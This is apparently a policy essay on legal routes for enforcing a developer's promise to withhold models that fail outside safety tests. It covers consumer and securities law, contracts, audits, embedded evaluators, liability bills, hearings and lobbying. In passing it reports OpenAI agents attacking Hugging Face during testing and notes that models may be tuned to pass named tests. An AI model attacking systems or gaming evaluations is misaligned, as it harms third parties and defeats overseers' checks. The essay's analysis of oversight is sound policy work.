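Suppose a developer makes roughly the promise that Julie Menin asked for in New York, that it will not release a model that fails an outside safety test. If the company then releases a model that failed, usually nobody can sue over the broken promise itself. A promise to the public is rarely a contract, because nobody gave the company anything in return, so breaking it has legal consequences only where some other law applies.

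The promise is also too loose for most courts. It leaves open who runs the test, what counts as failing, and whether a trial with ten business customers is a release. A tighter version might read:

> Before anyone outside the company uses a new model, [named laboratory] will run [named test]. If the model scores above [threshold], we will withhold it until that laboratory confirms in writing that our safeguards work. We will publish the result and give 90 days' notice before changing this promise.

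| Route | Who acts | What they must show | Speed | Cost of releasing the failed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Attorney general or Federal Trade Commission | The promise was likely to mislead customers | Months to sue, often years to win | A court order; in California, up to $2,500 per violation |
| Securities law | Securities regulator or shareholders | The company misled investors about something important | Often three years or more | Potentially hundreds of millions of dollars |
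| Government contract | The agency that buys the model | The promise was a term of the contract | Days to stop buying, years to recover money | The contract, and up to three times the government's loss |
| Law enforcing the company's framework | State attorney general | The framework contained the promise and the company broke it | Untested | Up to $1 million in California |
| Compulsory audit | Auditor, then a regulator | The company did not meet the audit standard | Depends on the audit timetable | Whatever the statute provides |
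| Liability for harm | The person harmed, or a government | The release caused harm, usually through carelessness | Years | The damage done, or nothing if nobody is hurt |
| Approval before release | Regulator | Usually the company must show the model is safe | Before release | The model stays off the market |

### Consumer-protection law

Under its 1983 policy, the Federal Trade Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect their decisions. The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. California's unfair-competition law is similar, and the state's attorney general does not have to find a customer who lost money.

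California is using that law against OpenAI. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments but failed to follow its own internal policies. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court order requiring the company to test its models safely. Associated Press reports that he also wants it to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Bonta sued four months after the Hugging Face attack and about two months after opening a formal investigation, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). A judgment could take much longer. In 2016 California sued Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic implants, and an appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties only in 2022.

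The statements Bonta complains about described what OpenAI said it was already doing. A promise about future releases is harder to challenge, because a company that meant it at the time and later changed its mind didn't lie. The promise becomes misleading if it is still on the company's website when the failed model goes on sale, so a careful company would delete it beforehand. Existing customers might still have a complaint. In 2004 the commission accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, of promising not to rent out customers' data, renting it out anyway and then rewriting the policy. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had made from the rentals.

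A developer may also argue that its safety statements are part of a public debate and are not advertising. Nike made this argument about its statements on conditions in its suppliers' factories, but in 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled that the statements could count as commercial speech. Nike later settled for $1.5 million.

Penalties can be much larger when many customers saw the claim. If a judge counted one violation for each of 100,000 Californian subscribers, the maximum would be $250 million, though judges can set a lower figure. The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It can negotiate an order, often lasting 20 years, then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and in 2019 paid $5 billion for breaking it. An order containing the New York promise would be more useful than most first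 fines, because the company could no longer change the promise alone.

For this route, a claim about the present works better than one about the future. For example, the claim "No model we sell has failed [named laboratory]'s test" becomes false on the day a model that failed it goes on sale.

### Securities law

Anthropic has had public shareholders since November. If it tells them something false about safety, the Securities and Exchange Commission can act, and so can investors who lost money. Investors suing over an ordinary announcement must usually prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. For a false statement in the prospectus, the document that offers the shares for sale, they don't have to prove either. The fraud rules also apply to private companies when they sell shares, so OpenAI could face a claim too.

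The securities regulator has used this power in cases involving physical dangers. In 2022 it sued the Brazilian mining company Vale for misleading investors about the safety of its dams, one of which had collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. The regulator alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates. Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023, more than four years after the collapse. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 over its assurances about the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, and its former chief executive paid $1 million himself.

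Anthropic's prospectus leaves investors little to sue over. The company told them that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release requires judgement, and that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). The document lists 93 pages of risks out of 335 pages in total (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as keeping the promise of embedded evaluators but making any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry.

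Such warnings help investors, but they also protect the company, because securities law punishes companies for misleading investors about a danger, not for creating it. If a developer announced that its model had failed the test and released it the same day, shareholders would have no grounds for complaint and might profit. Enforcement through securities law works best if the annual report contains a statement that executives would have to check before signing, such as "We released no model this year that had failed an outside test".

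### Government contracts

A government that buys AI can write the New York promise into the contract. Civil servants could then stop using a failed model within days. If the company had knowingly asked for payment while concealing the failure, the False Claims Act would let the government recover three times its loss, plus penalties. Employees are the most likely to know about a failed test, and they have a reason to report it because they can bring these cases on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

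The rocket manufacturer Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cyber-security requirements in federal contracts. The former employee who brought the case received $2.61 million. He had sued in 2015, so the case took about seven years to resolve despite the strong financial incentive.

A clause should require the company to certify, with each new model, that the named laboratory tested it and it passed. The clause should also say whether it covers every model the company releases or only those the government uses, since the public version may be more dangerous.

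An administration could write the four layers of the White House accord into contracts without a new law. But a large customer can also press a developer to weaken its promises. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

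### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53 is the most direct way to enforce a promise that a company has already written down. The attorney general has to show that a large developer's framework contained the promise and that the developer didn't follow it. There is no need to prove that a customer was misled, an investor lost money or anyone was harmed.

The New York promise would have to be in the framework, because this part of the act wouldn't apply to a promise an executive made only at a hearing. Naming the laboratory, the test and the threshold would also make a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex much less likely.

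The fine is small, but a bigger weakness is that a developer can rewrite the promise first and explain why afterwards. Legislators could fix this by making any weaker version take effect 90 days after publication, and only for models that haven't yet been tested.

### Compulsory audits

Several of the other routes need an outsider to establish that the model failed. An audit can do this, although it imposes no penalty itself. Three state bills take different approaches to outside review. Senate Bill 315 in Illinois centers on independent audits of large frontier developers. California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, giving those developers some protection from injury lawsuits. AB 1405, also in California, would require auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence.

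Under SB 813's original approach, a developer that broke the New York promise could have lost its certificate and the legal protection that came with it. That is a stronger incentive than a small fine, but a careless certifier would also have shielded a dangerous company from its victims' lawsuits. For any of these bills, the promise needs a standard the auditor can apply, such as "above this threshold on this test", because an auditor asked whether a company "takes appropriate measures" can do little more than describe them.

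#### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that chooses its auditor can also replace it, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing it and $27 million for other work there. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting what else auditors could sell to the companies they audit and creating a board to inspect the auditors. A listed company still pays its own auditor, but independent directors choose the firm.

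Unusually good evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment there in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013). They randomly selected some plants for a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less.

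The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from changing the source of the money. Measuring smoke is also far easier than testing a frontier model. But the experiment's basic design could work for AI, with developers paying a levy and a public body assigning evaluators from an approved list. Random assignment would be harder because so few groups have the skills, and METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

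#### Embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei promised on 12 September to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The companies' first arrangements differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
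| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, data, monitoring systems and staff |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages; substantive talks with staff who lack prior approval, unless OpenAI is told |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

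Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the Anthropic terms and adds that METR may publicly challenge a redaction. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed all four choices but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed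 able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking, whatever the reason.

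Evaluators' funding is a further problem. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic wants independent evaluators that, for example, do not hold its shares or receive its funding. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for the work of Accenture, the first evaluator it named, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Non-profit evaluators would use their own money. That avoids one conflict of interest but leaves the work dependent on donors, and a small charity may struggle to pay for enough staff.

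Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but large banks have teams of them. Six people could probably still check one narrow promise by spending an afternoon comparing the date of a failed test with the date of release.

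None of these evaluators can stop a release, but they make a breach more likely to become public, and an attorney general could then use their report as evidence. Their access agreements may be more enforceable than the public pledges that led to them. An agreement between METR and Anthropic, for example, could be a contract, and METR might then be able to sue if Anthropic blocked a report it had agreed to allow.

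### Liability for harm

Anyone hurt by the failed model can already sue. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that state laws on compensation for harm could apply to AI agents. Reuters reports more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. These cases concern what a chatbot told people, but an agent that acts by itself will raise different questions about who caused the damage.

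A victim usually has to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm. The failed test would be more useful to the victim than the promise, because it shows that the developer had been warned. The promise would help to show what precautions the developer itself considered reasonable.

Senator Josh Hawley wants Congress to make this liability explicit. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill by 1 October, as reported by Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* sets out the main terms of their AI Agent Accountability Act:

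- A developer would be liable, in civil and criminal law, if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards.
- Someone who knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking.
- Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop either of them.

The bill deals with an obstacle that Ohm described to the senators. Existing hacking laws often require proof of intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. Under the bill, prosecutors could instead argue that OpenAI knew what its agents could do and that its safeguards were inadequate. Both sides would then argue about what was "reasonable", and a failed outside test would be powerful evidence. But the bill covers only hacking, so releasing a model that had failed a test for helping to make biological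 weapons would not break this law.

Liability based on what a company knew could also discourage it from inviting outside testers, since each failed test could become evidence against it. The words "had reason to know" reduce that incentive, because a company couldn't escape liability just by avoiding tests. Ohm urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Avoiding a test would then do little to help the company in court.

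Liability is weakest for the largest disasters. A company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and after a catastrophe there may be no functioning court to order payment. American nuclear operators face a similar problem and must carry insurance. Requiring AI developers to do the same would make insurers ask about failed tests before a release, though insurers would have few past losses to base prices on.

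### Approval before release

A regulator that must approve each model before release could keep a failed one off the market. Senate negotiators were discussing a weaker power in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block some unsafe models. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

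A regulator's power to block a model and a developer's duty to obtain approval have different effects when the regulator is slow. Under a 1938 American law, a company could generally sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Since 1962, it has had to wait for approval. An AI rule like the 1938 law would limit delay, but an understaffed regulator might let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. Under a rule like the 1962 one, the developer would have to wait if the regulator were understaffed, and would have good reason to complain.

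The New York promise would become a condition of approval, with the test and threshold set in regulations that officials could update. The word "release" would need particular care. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so even a strictly enforced promise about releases would not have prevented the attack. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told senators that embedded evaluations should be compulsory during development and internal use. A law could likewise require an outside test before a company gives a new model internet access or lets it run unsupervised.

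### The dispute over binding rules

Some developers are asking for binding rules. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", including testing standards and independent assessments, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Amodei wants the government to be able to halt a dangerous model. In London, by contrast, Google DeepMind's witness preferred to talk about standards, and Meta's witness praised Britain's existing regulators. Trump, who has led the opposition in Washington, called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

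Companies may ask for rules because they fear what they are building, and a law would stop a less careful rival from gaining by ignoring the danger. They may also prefer one federal law to many state ones. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, which could be very valuable to a developer. A company can have both motives, so the details of a proposal are a better guide than the company's enthusiasm. A developer that wants to be bound should accept a tester it didn't choose and penalties large enough to affect a launch.

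Hawley distrusts the companies' requests. At his September hearing, he answered "no, no, no" to an antitrust exemption and to companies writing the regulations. His objection to the exemption is reasonable, because competitors that can legally agree to delay a dangerous model might also find it easier to agree on prices or keep out newcomers. But a pause required by law wouldn't need an agreement between companies. Companies that want to coordinate on something narrower, such as a shared test, can already ask the Justice Department whether it would object.

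His complaint about companies writing their own rules is harder to address, because the companies employ many of the people who understand the models. Legislators could hear the companies' technical evidence in public and let an agency with its own testers set the threshold. Klobuchar has said that any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models.

Others worry that early rules will protect the largest companies from competition. Europe's data-protection law offers some evidence. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% soon after the law took effect in 2018. The supplier market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share, though the overall changes had faded by the end of the year. An AI law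 can exempt smaller companies, as California's largely does, and a safety test costs little compared with training a frontier model. The risk is greater if the law requires an approved auditor and the established companies have already booked them all.

Rules could also lock in the wrong test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to know whether results held outside the tested settings. A bad test can block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, and companies will learn to pass whatever test the law names. Volkswagen did this with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. After the fraud came to light in 2015, Europe kept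 its emissions limits and added tests on real roads.

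## Whether hearings and public pressure lead to law

In 2026 New York's legislature voted almost unanimously to require on-screen warnings that AI platforms' answers might be wrong. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November, after trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies had lobbied against it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). She vetoed it even though polls showed growing public concern about AI, state senators had held a hearing on its risks that January, and ChatGPT already displayed a similar warning.

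### How to judge a hearing

A hearing can put new facts on the record, get a company to promise to act by a certain date, change what the company does, or lead to a law. Anyone with a transcript can check for new facts, such as Jason Kwon's admission in Sydney that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. It is much harder to show that a hearing led to a law, because so much else usually happens before the law passes.

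A hearing can't have prompted a bill that was written before it, though it may have helped the bill pass. A clause that addresses a problem first raised by a witness would be better evidence of the hearing's influence. The people involved are poor guides to what caused a change. The Institute for Government, a British think tank that interviewed more than forty people about the influence of select committees, observed that governments gain little from crediting committees with a change. Companies also have reason to say that they had planned a change anyway.

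A promise made at a hearing is only useful if someone checks it later. *Enhancing the Scrutiny Role of Select Committees* (Peckham, Dacre and colleagues, 2022) describes how the House of Commons health committee set up a panel of independent experts to grade the government's progress on its own commitments. Several of the paper's authors sat on the panel, so they are not neutral about its value, but an AI committee could copy the method. The Australian committee, for example, could set a deadline for Kwon's promised review of past tests and ask outside specialists to grade the result.

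### What committees achieve

In *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013), Meghan Benton and Meg Russell tracked recommendations that seven House of Commons select committees made between 1997 and 2010. The government accepted about 40% of them, at least in part, and eventually carried out a similar share. Recommendations for small changes were more likely to succeed, but about a third of those for large changes also succeeded.

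These figures may overstate the committees' influence, since a committee can recommend something ministers already intend to do. They may also understate it, since they count only recommendations. Officials told Benton and Russell that they sometimes changed a policy beforehand because they expected to have to defend it to a committee. AI companies might do the same, but they don't have to reply to a committee's report, whereas British ministers normally reply within two months.

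One British inquiry did lead quickly to a law. After banks were caught manipulating interest rates, Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards in 2012. In June 2013 it recommended making senior bankers personally responsible for named parts of their business, and Parliament made this law that December. The commission had the unusual advantage that a banking bill was already going through Parliament and some of the commission's members could amend it. A committee that reports when no suitable bill exists must first persuade the government to write one.

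#### Who supplies the information

Committees also depend on the witnesses they invite. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. A quarter of the witnesses were government officials, about 9% came from corporations and a little over 8% from universities or think tanks. For a smaller set of House hearings, the paper also counts words associated with analysis. Officials and researchers used the most and ordinary citizens the fewest, a gap of about 32 words in testimony of average length (1,923 words).

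That difference is small, and vocabulary is a crude measure of how informative testimony is. An executive can talk about data and assessments without revealing anything, and a parent's account of what a chatbot told a child may give a committee its most important fact.

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science until Republican leaders closed it in 1995. Committees that had relied most on information from within Congress then invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses, rather than more to make up for the loss. Perhaps their members needed expert staff to know whom to invite and what to ask. If so, hiring a few engineers may improve a committee's hearings on AI more than summoning another chief executive.

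### Are hearings theatre?

Critics say that members of Congress hold hearings to make speeches, and some evidence supports this. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Ju Yeon Park studied about a million statements by members at 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016. She paid online workers to compare pairs of statements and say which was more opinionated and less concerned with finding facts. She then trained software to score the rest.

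The same member grandstanded more when their party was in the minority. The increase was about 0.6 points when the president and the House majority came from different parties, and 1.3 points when one party controlled the government. These effects are modest, since the standard deviation of members' scores was 4.3. Committee chairs' statements scored more than four points lower than other members'. Park's explanation is that members who can't pass laws make speeches instead. The scores only rank statements against each other, so they don't measure what share of a hearing is grandstanding.

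Democrats will take control of the House in January 2027 while a Republican is president. Park's estimates imply that Democrats' average grandstanding score would barely change, because gaining the majority should lower it by about as much as facing a president from the other party should raise it. Republicans' average would rise by about two points. The estimated effect of divided government is very imprecise, though. If it were zero, Democrats' average would fall by 1.3 points and Republicans' would rise by only 0.6.

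Grandstanding also seems to help members win votes. In *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (2023), Park found that members tended to win a larger share of the vote after a Congress in which they had grandstanded more. A chair can still discourage it by holding hearings on solutions or on how a policy is working. Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024), in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, report that members grandstand less at these hearings than at hearings about problems. A hearing on the wording of an incident-reporting bill should therefore produce less grandstanding than one on whether AI will cause human extinction, though it will probably get less press coverage.

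A theatrical hearing can also have real effects. The political scientists Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler estimated that 20 extra days of investigative hearings in a month lowered a president's approval rating by about 2.5 points. Nobody has made a similar estimate for AI companies, but executives who send lawyers to negotiate over a hearing presumably expect it to affect their companies.

### What followed the AI hearings

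#### Washington

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a plan for a licensing body, but Congress never created one. In 2024 a separate group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it. There was little follow-up, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, which quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

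The 2023 hearing left a record of Altman's position that anyone could compare with what he said later. In May 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him about a system of prior government approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous". The comparison embarrassed OpenAI a little but did not lead to a licensing law.

Congress has acted on narrower subjects. In May 2025 it required websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a complaint. Teenage victims had told lawmakers their stories, but the bill also had the support of the president's wife and several large technology companies, and only two House members voted against it.

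It can be hard to tell whether a hearing caused a company to change its practice. In September 2025, parents whose children had died by suicide after using chatbots testified to Hawley's subcommittee. Hours earlier, Altman had announced that OpenAI was building a system to estimate users' ages. Six weeks later, Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, said it would stop open-ended chats with under-18s. The hearing very likely influenced the timing of Altman's announcement. But parents had already sued both companies, and the Federal Trade Commission had ordered them to supply information, so either company might have made its change without the hearing.

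Hawley and Chris Murphy had a bill on liability for hacking by AI agents ready by the day after Hawley's hearing in September 2026, so they must have begun drafting it before the hearing. The hearing may still bring it support, but unfinished bills lapse in January, so the new Congress will have to start with a new bill.

#### New York

Julie Menin's city bills also predated the hearing that publicised them. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) covered them on 25 September, ten days before the companies testified. A related proposal for a city office to handle complaints about AI dates from 20 May, two months before the public learned of the Hugging Face attack, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026).

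Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* describes the main proposals. Companies could not sell or deploy certain models in the city unless an outsider had validated them and a human could shut them down. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $25,000. People harmed by foreseeable misuse could sue a company that lacked reasonable safeguards. Someone whose complaint led the city to recover money could receive a quarter of it.

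The council was still considering the bills in early October and does not appear to have passed them since, though it has had little time. It can act against businesses when members agree. In November it voted 44–5 to ban companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. Menin also sponsored that bill, which was separate from the AI safety package.

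The council's earlier AI law suggests how long legislation can take. At a hearing in October 2024, summarised by citymeetings.nyc (2024), Menin proposed rules for the city's own use of AI. Thirteen months later, the council unanimously passed a package on that subject, which created an oversight office and a public list of the city's AI tools, StateScoop reported. Regulating city agencies is easier than regulating a laboratory in California, because the laboratory could challenge the city's authority in court.

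At state level, the two sponsors of the vetoed warning bill had a motive before any hearing took place, because in 2024 Meta's chatbot had invented sexual-harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both of them. One sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, also chaired the January 2026 hearing. The New York State Senate (2026) reports that she put labour representatives on the first panel because her committee saw workers as essential partners. This gave unions a prominent voice, but the hearing can't explain the bill, which grew out of the 2024 allegations.

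Hochul did sign two other AI bills that autumn. One stops chatbots that talk to children from posing as human or flattering them, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). The other bans toys with AI chatbots for five years. Both protect children, a cause few politicians want to be seen opposing, and neither restricts how a laboratory trains or tests its models.

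#### London and Canberra

Liam Byrne's committee published a report after its October hearing with the four developers. If its recommendations fare as well as those Benton and Russell studied, the government will act on somewhat more than a third of them, and on a smaller share of the ambitious ones. The report is already a modest result, because it put the companies' different thresholds for an unsafe model side by side.

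The Australian government was already acting before OpenAI testified. Anthony Albanese had announced an office to coordinate AI regulation earlier in 2026, and Pearlman reports that the government set up a task force on the breaches and was considering further rules. The breaches are therefore a more likely cause of any new Australian law than the hearing. Kwon's testimony may still help such a law pass, because he told the committee that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting, and the company would now find it awkward to lobby against it.

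### What the public thinks

Large majorities say they want AI regulated in polls of Americans by the Pew Research Center (published in April 2025) and Gallup (conducted that spring), and of Australians by JWS Research (conducted in August 2026).

| Survey | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 5,410 US adults | Government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough | 21% too far, 58% not far enough |
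| Gallup, 3,128 US adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| JWS Research, Australian public | AI is a risk or an opportunity | 44% risk, 17% opportunity, 28% conflicted |

Gallup's question is the most informative because respondents had to accept slower development to get the rules. But it didn't mention falling behind China, which opponents of regulation would ask about, and some of the 80% might have answered differently if it had. The Australian survey came before the Medicare breach became public, so the breach can't explain its result.

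A survey also can't show how much people care. Someone may want AI regulated and still vote based on food prices. A politician can therefore ignore the 80% at little risk, especially if the 9% includes large donors.

### What the public can do

| Means | Who is represented | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | A sample of adults | Nothing |
| Employees' letter | Staff willing to sign | Nothing by law, but staff can threaten to leave |
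| Protest | People with time to attend | Nothing directly |
| Election | Citizens who vote | A change of officials |
| Ballot measure | Voters in places that allow one | A law |
| Shareholder resolution | Investors, in proportion to their votes | Usually nothing |
| Citizens' assembly | A randomly chosen cross-section | Nothing, unless officials agree to act on it |

#### Employees and protesters

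Employees have more power than other members of the public because a laboratory can't easily replace them. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. No legislature has made OpenAI act as quickly, though the staff weren't asking for safeguards. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

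Letters are less effective when few people sign them or when they ask for a law. The thirteen current and former AI company employees who asked for a right to warn the public in 2024 lacked the leverage of a larger group. California passed a law protecting some whistleblowers the next year, but legislators had been working on the idea before the letter appeared.

Protesters have gathered outside several laboratories, and in 2025 one went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office for weeks without persuading the company to stop development. Opponents of data centres have been much more successful. The research group Data Center Watch counted $64 billion in American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Companies need approval from officials who answer to local residents to build a data centre, but they can train a model without anyone's permission.

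#### Elections

Hochul's change of mind on data centres is probably the best example of public pressure moving an official in 2026. In May she said she was not considering a full moratorium. Within months she had imposed a moratorium of up to a year by executive order and was campaigning on it, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). Voters' distrust of data centres was an obvious reason. But lawmakers had also passed a stricter moratorium, so she may have wanted her own milder one in place before deciding whether to sign theirs. She has until the end of December to decide.

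The Democrats who won Congress in November will find it harder to pass a law than to issue a subpoena, because President Trump can veto a bill and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. The new majority can claim public support for AI regulation, but the surveys are better evidence of that than the election, in which voters were also weighing taxes, immigration and Trump himself.

#### Ballot measures

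In some American states, citizens can propose a law and put it to a vote. California requires about 547,000 valid signatures. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, collected enough for a measure on data privacy and offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed a similar law. The legislature did so unanimously within days. The threat worked because a law passed by voters would have been much harder for legislators to amend.

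Companies can also use ballot measures. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other delivery and taxi apps spent more than $200 million on a Californian measure that let them treat drivers as contractors, and won with nearly 59% of the vote. OpenAI proposed a measure on children and chatbots for California's 2026 ballot, then merged it in January with a rival one from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. A ballot measure can bind a frontier developer, but its supporters have to fund a campaign, and the developer can usually outspend them.

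#### Shareholders

Shareholders in a listed American company can put a resolution to its annual meeting if they have held $25,000 worth of shares for a year, or a smaller amount for longer. Anyone who bought Anthropic shares when it listed in November 2026 must wait until at least November 2027 to do so. Most such resolutions are advisory. In 2024 a request that Apple report on its use of AI won 37.5% of the vote. That was high for a proposal opposed by management, but it still failed. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can defeat any resolution alone.

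#### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people hear from experts and discuss a subject before making recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in early 2024, when 60 residents met over three weekends. Such a group is much more representative than the audience at a hearing, and its members have time to learn, but the Belgian panel could only advise.

Citizens' assemblies have influenced law when politicians linked them to a formal decision. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion. A parliamentary committee then considered its report, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year by 66% to 34%. AI companies have also consulted the public. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot, but the company decided what to do with the results.

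### Lobbying and campaign money

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The figures for 2025 are rounded:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | $3 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | $3 million |
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | $26 million |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying spending grew more than tenfold in two years. Meta spends much more, partly because it also lobbies on privacy, advertising and children's use of social media. The lobbying reports leave out most lobbying of state governments and don't break spending down by bill.

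In August 2025 investors and executives, including Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set up Leading the Future, a political group opposed to strict state regulation, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Targeting him may discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar bills. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

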